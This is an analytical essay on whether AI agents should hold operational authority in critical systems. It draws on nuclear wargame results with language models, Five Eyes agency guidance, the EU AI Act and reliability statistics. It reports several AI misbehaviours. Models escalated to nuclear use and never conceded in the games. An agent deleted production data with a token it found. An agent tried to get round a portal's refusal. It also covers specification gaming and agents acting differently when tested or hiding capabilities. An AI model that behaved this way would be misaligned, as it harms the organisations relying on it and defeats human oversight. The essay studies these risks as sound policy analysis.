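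In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

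At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21games (95%). In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning a large attack on the other country. The table gives the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
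| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. The game included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, and these caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

Deadlines made the largest difference to GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

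In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

These results do not show that AI would start a nuclear war if a government let it. The game's rules reward escalation, because the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead wins the game. Nuclear strikes weaken both sides' forces, but civilian deaths do not affect the score, so a model that plays to win has a good reason to use nuclear weapons. The instructions also told some players that their opportunity might not come again, which added to the pressure. No human players took part, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne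 also acknowledges that twenty-one games is a small number.

A game is also very different from a command system. In a real crisis, a leader hears from officers, diplomats and lawyers who disagree, and people further down the chain of command can question an order. The models in the game had no advisers, and their moves took effect at once. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He expects AI to have more influence over the choice of targets, judgments about escalation and communication in a crisis.

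The effect of deadlines is the most useful result for that kind of advisory work. An armed force might test a model on calm planning exercises, find it cautious and then rely on it in a war, when nearly every decision has a deadline. It could run each test crisis twice, with and without a time limit, and compare the advice. It should also check which options the model leaves out, because a commander who reads five suggested responses to an attack may not notice that none of them is a ceasefire.

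## Government advice and law on agents in critical systems

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published the most detailed official guidance urging caution about AI agents. Organisations are not legally required to follow it. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk uses do not start until December 2027, and it places fewer limits than the guidance does on what an agent may do by itself.

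### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job requires, as with the hypothetical procurement agent that an attacker used to approve payments. Another example is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Stolen credentials are also a privilege risk. If ten agents share one key, a thief who copies it can pose as any of them.

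Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. In the agencies' example, a company connects its customer-support agent to another supplier's scheduling tool. The software checks permissions once, at start-up, and remembers the result. An attacker who later takes over the scheduling tool can still use those old permissions. Because the company has not properly separated its agents, the attacker can also reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

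The agencies illustrate behaviour risks with an agent that installs security updates on a company's computers and has permission to change files anywhere on them. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the company loses its record of who connected to its network. This is also a privilege problem, because an agent that installs updates does not need permission to delete logs.

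Specification gaming is another behaviour risk, and narrower permissions help less with it. A company's agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates, because installing them means restarting the server. If the restarts take ten minutes a month, turning off updates raises the server's uptime from about 99.98% to 100%, which improves the agent's results. The company may notice nothing until an attacker exploits a weakness that a missing update would have fixed. The agencies recommend making security part of the agent's goal and testing for such shortcuts. The company could also stop counting planned restarts as downtime, so that installing updates no longer worsens the agent's results.

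Structural risks arise when agents depend on each other. In the agencies' example, a small flaw makes a group of agents keep replanning and handing tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded. Some agents then produce made-up results, which others accept as true. Similarly, suppose a hospital agent cannot reach the pharmacy's database and invents a stock of 400 vaccine doses. A second agent cancels the next delivery because the stock looks sufficient, and a third books 400 patients. The patients will arrive to find no vaccine, even though the second and third agents acted sensibly on the information they received.

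The hospital would then need to work out which agent was responsible for the mistake. This could be difficult because each agent may keep its own log, and the logs can be long, repetitive and hard to connect. Some of the work may also happen inside tools that the hospital does not monitor.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies do not estimate how often such failures happen. But the PocketOS deletion, one week before the agencies published, involved at least three of the groups: privilege, design and configuration, and behaviour.

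### What the agencies ask for

The agencies want organisations to introduce agents in phases, widening their access and independence as evaluations support it and reducing both after failures. A payroll office might let an agent recommend corrections at first, then prepare them, and later carry out the small ones. On the cloud network that Malik and colleagues describe, by contrast, good behaviour does not earn an agent more authority. Their approach seems safer for actions that nobody can undo, because a thousand correct small payments are little evidence of how the agent would handle a rare large one. Phasing makes more sense when an agent is taking on more of the same kind of work, such as moving from one office's timesheets to ten.

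The agencies say a person should approve high-impact actions in advance, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, where an error would do serious damage. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is needed. Otherwise, an agent that misclassified a deletion as harmless would go ahead without asking. The designers should classify actions by their likely effect and how easily someone can reverse them.

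Several other controls would limit the damage from a bad decision. The agencies recommend isolating high-risk agents from other systems and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. They also recommend denying agents write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete logs. These two log controls would have stopped the update agent from erasing the firewall's records.

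When a situation is uncertain, an agent should by default stop and refer it to a person. This is good advice but hard to follow, because the agent may not recognise that it is uncertain. The agencies warn that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly, not to identify the limits of their knowledge. This safeguard is more dependable when ordinary software triggers it. At PocketOS, for example, a program could have halted the agent as soon as the credential failed to match, however confident the agent was in its solution.

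Requiring human approval for agents' actions takes staff time. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, cites a Gartner prediction that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. It also reports that only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for their agents. If each of the 150,000 agents asked for one approval a day and each approval took three minutes, the company would need more than 900 people working full time on approvals. It would therefore have to reserve human approval for a small share of actions, so how it classifies actions matters a great deal.

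The agencies also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task before automating it. For example, an agent that compiles a weekly report nobody reads adds risk without benefit.

### How the agencies limit agents and support their adoption

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but they also note that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence.

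The two statements are consistent if the agents in these sectors do minor jobs. An agent that books meeting rooms at a power company works in critical infrastructure, but a mistake would inconvenience only a few people. However, this does not account for the mission-critical work, or explain why the agencies describe controls for high-stakes actions. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need to require approval from several agents and a person for one action, or to issue temporary credentials for high-impact operations.

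The controls could be meant for organisations that have already gone further than the agencies would like, or they could be conditions for doing more later. The guidance's conclusion supports the second explanation, because it advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally. It also applies its most cautious advice to the period before security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. But the agencies do not define "low-risk" or say how to decide when that period is over.

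Many organisations will probably treat the list of controls as permission to use agents for sensitive work today, although it is not. A manager who wants an agent to pay suppliers can point to the logs, approvals and isolation and argue that these make the task low-risk. Official summaries make this argument easier. When CISA (2026), one of the six agencies, announced the guidance, it advised against broad or unrestricted access but left out the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Crowell & Moring likewise describe low-risk tasks as the place to begin.

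The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) moved further towards supporting adoption in its note of 24 July, which followed the OpenAI test in which AI models broke into Hugging Face. It concluded that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their security. It recommended starting with "lower-risk" uses before expanding agents' autonomy, privileges and scope. It also asked for human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions, which implies that agents will sometimes be involved in them.

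Cyber defence may not be a low-risk or non-sensitive task, because an agent that looks for intruders has to read records of employees' network activity and may need to lock accounts or disconnect computers to stop an attack. The agency still has a good reason to support this use, since the Hugging Face break-in suggests that attackers will also be able to use capable agents. If an intruder gets into a hospital's network at 3 am, an agent might disconnect the infected laptop within seconds, while an on-call engineer might need half an hour.

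The value of a fast response depends on what the agent disconnects. Staff can reconnect a laptop the next morning if the agent disconnects it by mistake, but if it disconnects the server that holds patients' allergies and prescriptions, doctors may have to treat people without that information until somebody notices. A hospital could let the agent isolate laptops by itself and require approval for servers. This applies the agencies' advice about reversibility to individual actions, which is more useful than judging whether cyber defence as a whole is low-risk.

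### Which uses count as high-risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to what an AI system is for. Most duties relevant to agents in critical systems apply to "high-risk" uses. A system can be high-risk because its use appears on a list in the Act, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law.

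The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a copy of the Act's explanation of this category, states that these systems are included because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale. INNOQ's *Annex III* shows that the list also includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare, and assessing whether people can repay loans. The list also covers employment uses such as recruitment, promotion and dismissal.

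The table applies the Act to several kinds of agent.

| Agent's job | Probable position under the Act | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who receives a public benefit | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Setting the chlorine dose at a waterworks | High-risk if a failure would endanger health | 2 December 2027 |
| Renewing prescriptions | Probably high-risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
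| Correcting payslips under an existing contract | Probably not high-risk | None |
| Paying suppliers' invoices | Not on the list | None |
| Choosing military targets | Outside the Act | None |

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, as reflected in the last row.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk because of its use, not its level of authority. A program that only recommends whether a bank should lend to someone is high-risk, while an agent that can spend all the money in a company's bank account is not. There is some logic to this, because the high-risk rules protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company can be expected to look after its own money. Crowell & Moring are therefore too broad when they include "high-autonomy agents" among the systems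 that the Act classifies as high-risk, since autonomy alone does not put an agent in that category.

The boundary is hardest to find in infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amendment, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a waterworks might use AI to adjust its chlorine dose and reduce waste. The purpose is efficiency, but a large enough error could make people ill, so the system appears to be high-risk.

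The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May before the change became law, seem to suggest the opposite. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the guidelines exclude systems designed to optimise performance or cost, unless they also perform a direct protective function. The guidelines also leave AI used solely for cyber security out of the critical infrastructure category. An agent that defends a power company's network might therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties even if it could disconnect a control-room computer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

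Some systems with a listed use can avoid the high-risk category if they do not materially influence a decision. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's examples include sorting documents and looking up regulations. An agent that files benefit applications by date could qualify, but one that recommends refusing an application probably could not, because it has assessed the case. A developer that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the draft guidelines cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a developer cannot avoid the rules just by dividing a decision among several agents.

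### What human oversight the Act requires

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. At a waterworks, a safe stop could mean handing chlorine dosing back to a conventional controller. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

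The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve an AI system's action before it takes effect. A waterworks, for example, could let AI change a chemical dose every five minutes while an operator watches the readings and can stop it. Article 14 is strictest about AI that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt the police and border authorities. The Act has no similar rule for AI that opens a switch on a high-voltage line.

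The six agencies go further and ask for prior approval of every high-impact action. This would not work for equipment that has to act faster than a person can, such as protective relays. For actions that can wait, prior approval gives better protection than a stop button, which is of little use once a payment has left the bank or a patient has taken a drug.

### Why the duties start later

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The delay is defensible because a company that had to comply without standards might have spent heavily on the wrong measures. But it gives organisations another 16 months to connect agents to critical systems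 before the duties apply.

Many systems will remain exempt after that date. For types of system already on the market, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption suits a pump controller that stays the same for fifteen years, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent, whose supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. If a new model counts as a significant change, most agents will soon lose the exemption. Otherwise, an agent sold in 2027 could behave quite differently in 2029 and still be exempt.

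The Digital Omnibus does strengthen supervision in one respect. When one company or corporate group makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, the European AI Office will usually supervise the system instead of a national authority. The office can demand access to the system, inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. This could help with agents from large AI companies, whose models a small national regulator might struggle to examine.

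### Binding limits outside the European Union

Most of the American rules for agents that Crowell & Moring describe are still in preparation. The Defense Department plans mandatory cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, and the May guidance may influence them. A proposed clause for federal contracts would make AI suppliers keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. This would help investigators but would not limit what an agent can do. Ninety days may also be too short. Services Australia received OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal 83 days after the break-in, so under a 90-day rule it could have had a week to ask for the logs before OpenAI was free to delete them.

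Some older American rules limit agents, although they were not written with agents in mind. A broker must block orders above its set limits whether a person or an AI system sends them. Utah had to waive parts of its licensing law before Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions. A Pentagon directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons. Each rule covers one activity, and none would have prevented an agent from deleting a car-rental company's bookings.

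The May guidance, which the British cyber agency helped write, creates no legal duties in Britain or the other four countries. China issued its own policy on agents a week later. According to Crowell & Moring, the policy sets out common safety principles and promotes rapid adoption, as part of a national strategy that aims for 90% AI integration in key industries by 2030.

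## The general arguments for and against

The case for giving AI agents operational authority begins by comparing them with the people and older software that do these jobs now. Those people and systems also fail, as the Phoenix payroll system and the 2003 blackout showed. If an agent would do less harm in the same job, the organisation should let the agent do it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, reason this way about agents that act for consumers online. They compare a web full of agents with today's web, where platforms already steer people's attention, rather than with a neutral ideal.

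The comparison is fair, but it has to cover the severity of mistakes as well as their number. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimate an agent's risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and point out that most failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Suppose a payroll clerk makes 20 mistakes in every 10,000 corrections, and each costs £50 to put right, for a total of £1,000. An agent makes only five such mistakes, costing £250. But once in every 100,000 corrections it also applies a change to a whole site and wrongly pays out £72,000, which averages £7,200 per 10,000 corrections. The agent makes about a quarter as many mistakes as the clerk, but its mistakes cost £7,450 in total, more than seven times as much.

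A £5,000 cap on the agent's daily payments would reverse that result. The rare mistake would then cost an average of £500 per 10,000 corrections, making the agent's total £750, less than the clerk's £1,000. Few employers could calculate this today, because suppliers seldom publish error rates and the rare, expensive mistake may not have happened yet. An employer should also compare both options with a clerk who uses an agent that can only read and recommend, which may save nearly as much time.

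### Delay also has victims

Refusing to give an agent authority can also harm people who are already waiting for pay corrections, prescriptions or benefits. If the agent could do some of this work sooner, withholding authority protects some people from its mistakes but leaves others to suffer from the delay. Pattison and colleagues add that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants.

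The strength of this argument depends on which step causes the delay, as in Utah's prescription pilot. Suppose a benefit claim waits 60 days for an official to gather the documents and then takes her five minutes to approve. An agent that only prepares the claim could remove nearly all of the wait. The argument becomes stronger if prepared claims start to pile up waiting for her approval. Holding off on giving the agent authority to approve claims can also produce useful evidence, since the office can compare the agent's recommendations with the official's decisions only while she still makes them.

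### Some failures appear only in use

Epic, a health records software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it did well in tests partly by relying on diagnoses doctors had already made.

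Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, describe this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The case supports an argument for giving access in stages. Tests leave out some of the conditions in which a system will work, so some failures appear only in use. An organisation that never lets an agent act will not discover them, while one that gives it full access at once may discover them only after serious harm. So access should begin where mistakes do little harm and widen as the system's record improves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen anyway. They think a system would have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions, and that one that took its instructions too literally would fail at that earlier stage.

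That describes a careful organisation well, but PocketOS never decided that its agent had earned the authority to delete production data. The agent found a token that allowed it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also disputes the prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly. If companies adopt agents faster than they can study them, they may skip the early stages.

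Experience doesn't always make a system better, either. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from four companies' tests on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Disengagements per mile became rarer at Cruise and Pony AI, but Waymo and Zoox showed no clear trend. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor call Waymo the leader in safety and say Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence. The data cover only two years, and Waymo may have had less room to improve. Still, a measure can improve while the most serious danger remains. For example, a payroll office might widen an agent's access because its clerks overrule it less often, when they have stopped checking its work.

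### Containing an unreliable part

Engineers routinely build dependable systems from parts they expect to fail. A payment limit, a separate backup or a withheld permission works whatever the agent decides. If controls like these can keep every failure small and repairable, an organisation can safely use an agent that is not very reliable.

Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were "an untrusted service account". A separate program, which the agent cannot change or switch off, should check each proposed action against the tools, targets and limits for the task. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that such checks belong outside the AI model because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is advertising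 a product or stealing passwords. Giving the model enough private information to judge would violate the principle of least privilege.

Financial markets already use this approach. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices. Regulators afterwards introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Neither a circuit breaker nor the position limit that Knight Capital lacked depends on identifying the faulty program.

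But containment has gaps. A limit stops only the harm its designer could describe. Controls can also fail, as when PocketOS lost its ordinary backups along with its data. And an agent may try to get round a control, as OpenAI's agent did when the Medicare portal refused it data. The AI Futures Project disputes that control is enough without alignment (an AI system's own aims matching what people want from it).

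That objection will matter more as agents become more capable, but it applies much less to a payment limit that the bank enforces on its own computers than to a rule in a file that the agent can edit. Containment is the most persuasive argument for granting authority, because it doesn't require anyone to predict how the agent will fail. But it supports authority over a test server with separate backups much better than authority over drugs or weapons, where nobody can undo the harm a mistake causes.

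### What a clean record proves

The first argument for withholding authority is that a clean test record cannot rule out rare failures, and the worst failures may be rare. An agent that works at a large scale will run into rare failures often, so a clean record is not enough to justify giving it authority to execute.

Suppose an agent has corrected 3,000 payslips without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a record would be about 5% (0.999 to the power of 3,000). The employer can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.1% or lower. (Dividing three by 3,000, as with Utah's renewals, gives the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.) If the employer then lets the agent correct 25,000 payslips a week, or 1.3 million a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,300 serious failures a year.

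The figure of 1,300 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The employer would need 300,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to 13 a year.

The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- Every run has the same chance of failure, and one failure does not make another more likely.
- The test cases resemble the ones the agent will meet later.
- Somebody would have noticed every serious failure.
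- The agent stays the same.

The last assumption is especially doubtful. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change, so if a supplier replaces the model every three months, much of the record stops counting as evidence each time. An attacker deliberately violates the second assumption by choosing the cases that the agent handles worst. Even the eight months without an unauthorised change on a cloud provider's network are evidence only about those agents under those controls.

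Other industries have reliability targets too strict to confirm by testing alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error to show with 95% confidence that it had met the target, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. The industry therefore also has to rely on knowledge of how an aircraft's parts work and fail, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model.

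A supporter could reply that employers give a new clerk the job after an interview and a few weeks of supervision, without first asking for 3,000 perfect corrections. But a clerk might handle only a few hundred corrections a month, so someone has time to notice a bad habit before it affects many people. The agent in the example would complete its 3,000 runs in less than a day. An employer could reduce this difference by limiting how many corrections the agent may make before someone reviews a sample.

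### How errors build up in a long task

Many tasks need dozens of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). So an agent that seems reliable in a short demonstration may be unfit for a long job unattended.

This assumes that errors are independent, that any error ruins the task and that the agent never corrects itself. In practice, agents do correct some mistakes. If an agent repairs nine out of ten errors before they matter, its effective reliability per step rises to 99.9%, and it completes about 95% of its tasks. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks, in which case more than 60% of tasks will be error-free even without repairs.

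Self-correction works well for tasks such as writing software, where the agent can run the program, see it fail and try again. It works less well when a step takes effect at once. An agent that pays the wrong supplier on step 30 may notice on step 31, but that is too late to stop the payment. Completing a task can also hide the fact that an agent exceeded its authority. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed work down a chain of command. In some cases, longer chains led to more breaches of authorisation even as the agents completed more of their tasks. They recommend checking each important action against the original permission rather than a summary passed between agents.

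### When a thousand firms fail together

A low average failure rate can hide a large risk if many organisations fail for the same reason. If 1,000 firms each use a payroll agent that fails one day in 1,000, an average of one firm has a failure each day.

Suppose 1,000 firms use AI agents to run payroll, and each firm has a one in 1,000 chance of a failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, ten or more firms will fail on the same day about once in nine million days, or 25,000 years. If all the agents use the same model and a fault in it causes every failure, all 1,000 firms will fail together roughly once every three years, and none will fail on the other days. The average is still one failure per day, but payroll specialists who could rescue ten firms in a day could not rescue all 1,000.

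Each firm sees one bad day in 1,000 in both cases, so it has little reason to pay more for a different model. The real situation will lie somewhere between the two extremes. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models, software and update channels can expose seemingly independent organisations to the same failure, and that a map of their physical connections would not show this.

Correlated failure also weakens the case for having one agent check another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 18,000 test tasks in which one agent handed work to a second. When both were copies of the same small model, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did. If each copy failed on 10% of tasks, for example, the second would succeed on only about one in 20 of the tasks the first had failed, compared with 18 in 20 if their errors were independent.

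Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different supplier brought no significant further reduction. Some of the overlap might come from the second agent building on the first one's mistakes, although this would not explain why changing the model helped. The work is by independent researchers. The 90% figure is for one small model, so larger models may overlap less.

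Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses three agents that answer the same question and decide by majority vote. The vote corrects an error that only one agent makes, but not an error that they all share. The system also cannot be more reliable than the program that counts the votes. Sending disagreements to a person would help in some cases, but that person would also make mistakes, and would never see the cases in which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer.

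There is still a good case for sharing a model. When a supplier finds a fault, it can fix it for every customer. With 1,000 different models, there would be 1,000 sets of faults and fewer people looking for each. Customers can keep much of this benefit if the supplier introduces changes gradually. If ten firms get each new version a week before the other 990, a fault that shows up quickly will stop ten payrolls instead of 1,000. A fault that appears only in the new tax year would still affect all of them.

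### Why tests can mislead

Before giving an agent authority, an organisation needs to predict how the agent will behave, and it does this mainly from tests. If the agent behaves differently in a test from how it behaves at work, a good test result may not justify giving it authority.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour while someone is evaluating them, and that some AI systems have hidden their capabilities or given false information. This can cause trouble even if an agent has no plan to deceive anyone. Suppose a company tests its payment agent with invoices from "Test Supplier Ltd", all for round sums. If the agent has learned to be careful with material that looks like a test, it will be careful with those invoices and perhaps less careful with real ones.

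The agencies also note that small changes in wording can alter the results of many current evaluations, and that the evaluations only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that these gaps make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in critical infrastructure. Researchers often assume they can test offline and examine the model, but an electricity company has to keep its equipment running, has only short periods for testing, and may depend on a model its supplier won't let it inspect.

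Rabanser and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence on how predictable agents are. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, introduced faults in the tools and asked each model how confident it was in its work.

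Over those two years, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Models that could do a task often didn't succeed on every attempt. On the study's scale, a model that succeeds at a task four times out of five scores 0.36 out of 1 for consistency. One that fails all five times scores 1, because its failure is predictable and an employer can give the task to someone else. Many models were also sensitive to harmless rewording. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

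Recent models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones and rarely committed serious violations, and their stated confidence was closer to their success rate. But on the general research tasks, they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent needs that ability if it is to stop and ask when it is unsure. The study used only two sets of tasks and connected the models to tools in only one way for each, so a well-designed commercial product might do better.

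Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents with more autonomy should be required to be more reliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a person who checks its work but unacceptable if it works alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about deception by AI, which they treat as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release, partly with the help of AI. They may be right, but that doesn't help an organisation that has to decide this year. It can try the agent on real cases without letting it act, as a payroll office might, because real cases contain no sign that they are a test. But it still won't learn how suppliers, patients or attackers would respond to the agent's actions.

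### Why human approval weakens with use

Many people would accept an imperfect agent as long as a person approves what it does, but that person is subject to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which is strongest when the machine is nearly always right. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the underlying problem. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and their manual skills fade before an emergency requires them.

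Making an agent more accurate can therefore reduce the errors that get through by less than its owner expects. Suppose an agent gets 500 out of 10,000 payments wrong and an alert clerk catches 400 of them, so 100 wrong payments go out. The supplier then improves the agent, and it gets only 100 wrong. But the clerk has become used to seeing correct payments and catches only 20 of the errors, so 80 wrong payments still go out. The agent's errors have fallen by 80%, but the number of wrong payments that go out has fallen by only 20%.

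The best reply is that organisations can design approval better. Besides reserving it for serious actions and giving the clerk independent information, an employer can occasionally plant known errors in the queue and count how many she catches. This would measure how well she checks, which a log of approvals cannot do, and finding an occasional error might keep her alert. The employer must ensure that no planted error is paid. If her catch rate falls, the employer should slow the agent down or reduce its authority.

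### Why connected systems fail in unforeseen ways

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators cannot fully foresee, and the systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Small faults that would be harmless separately can then combine into a disaster. His best-known example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. He also warned that an extra safety device can make a system less safe, because it adds another part that can interact with the rest.

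AI agents can connect systems that used to be separate, choose steps that nobody specified, and act faster than staff can follow. Darius and colleagues use the term "emergent behaviour" for effects that arise from the interaction of several parts and that nobody could deduce from any one of them. An organisation could therefore test each agent thoroughly and still miss a failure caused by its interaction with other parts of the system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend analysing the whole system, including its people, equipment and AI models, because they consider it insufficient to check each component separately.

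Commercial aviation is a reason not to treat Perrow's conclusion as inevitable. It is complex and often leaves little time to correct mistakes, yet fatal accidents are rare. Airlines and regulators achieved this over decades by investigating accidents and sharing what they learned. Companies that use AI agents have no comparable system yet.

Organisations can also loosen the coupling. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final gives people time to notice a mistake, even if nobody predicted its cause. A daily payment limit and a playbook with fixed steps have a similar effect. These measures slow the agent down, so an organisation that wants an agent mainly for its speed will be tempted to remove them.

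### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some opponents go further and argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, meaning agents that can write and run their own programs without limits that a person controls. They say the danger grows as people give up more control, and that at the extreme nobody can reliably stop the agent. They conclude that full autonomy is not worth the extra danger, because agents with limits can provide most of the benefits.

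Pattison and colleagues start from nearly the opposite position, arguing that a person entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an agent, since the agent only exercises a right the person already has. They say a service should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means that works. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection to sweeping precautions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that a government needs a stronger justification for restricting an activity without clear evidence of harm, particularly if it could make society more resilient instead.

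These are good replies to a general ban, but they do little to justify operational authority over critical systems. A person may let an agent spend her own money, but a payroll clerk has no such right to hand over the power to pay wages, because that power belongs to the employer. Similarly, a grid operator holds his authority on behalf of everyone who uses electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions that a government imposes on AI companies, so their objection does not apply to a hospital that limits its own agent.

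The argument for a ban on full autonomy also does not apply to most agents now at work in payroll, medicine and finance, because they have some limits and would not count as fully autonomous. Such agents can still do great harm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data was doing a routine task that a person had given it. A rule about authority, such as requiring approval for any irreversible deletion, would have addressed that danger more directly than a ban on full autonomy.

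### Losing control one step at a time

People could also lose control through a series of reasonable steps, without any agent failing. Suppose a city first lets an agent sort its housing applications, then recommend decisions, and then approve the easy ones. Each step works well and saves time, so the city doesn't replace officials who retire. After ten years, nobody on the staff can judge a difficult application without the agent or explain the agent's decisions to the council. Elected councillors still have the legal power to change the policy, but they no longer have the staff to do it.

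Part of this happened without AI when Canada's government let go the pay advisers it later needed to repair its Phoenix payroll system. Darius and colleagues distinguish sudden disasters from slow harm that spreads through a society. They give social media as an example of slow harm because it has increased political division without any single breakdown.

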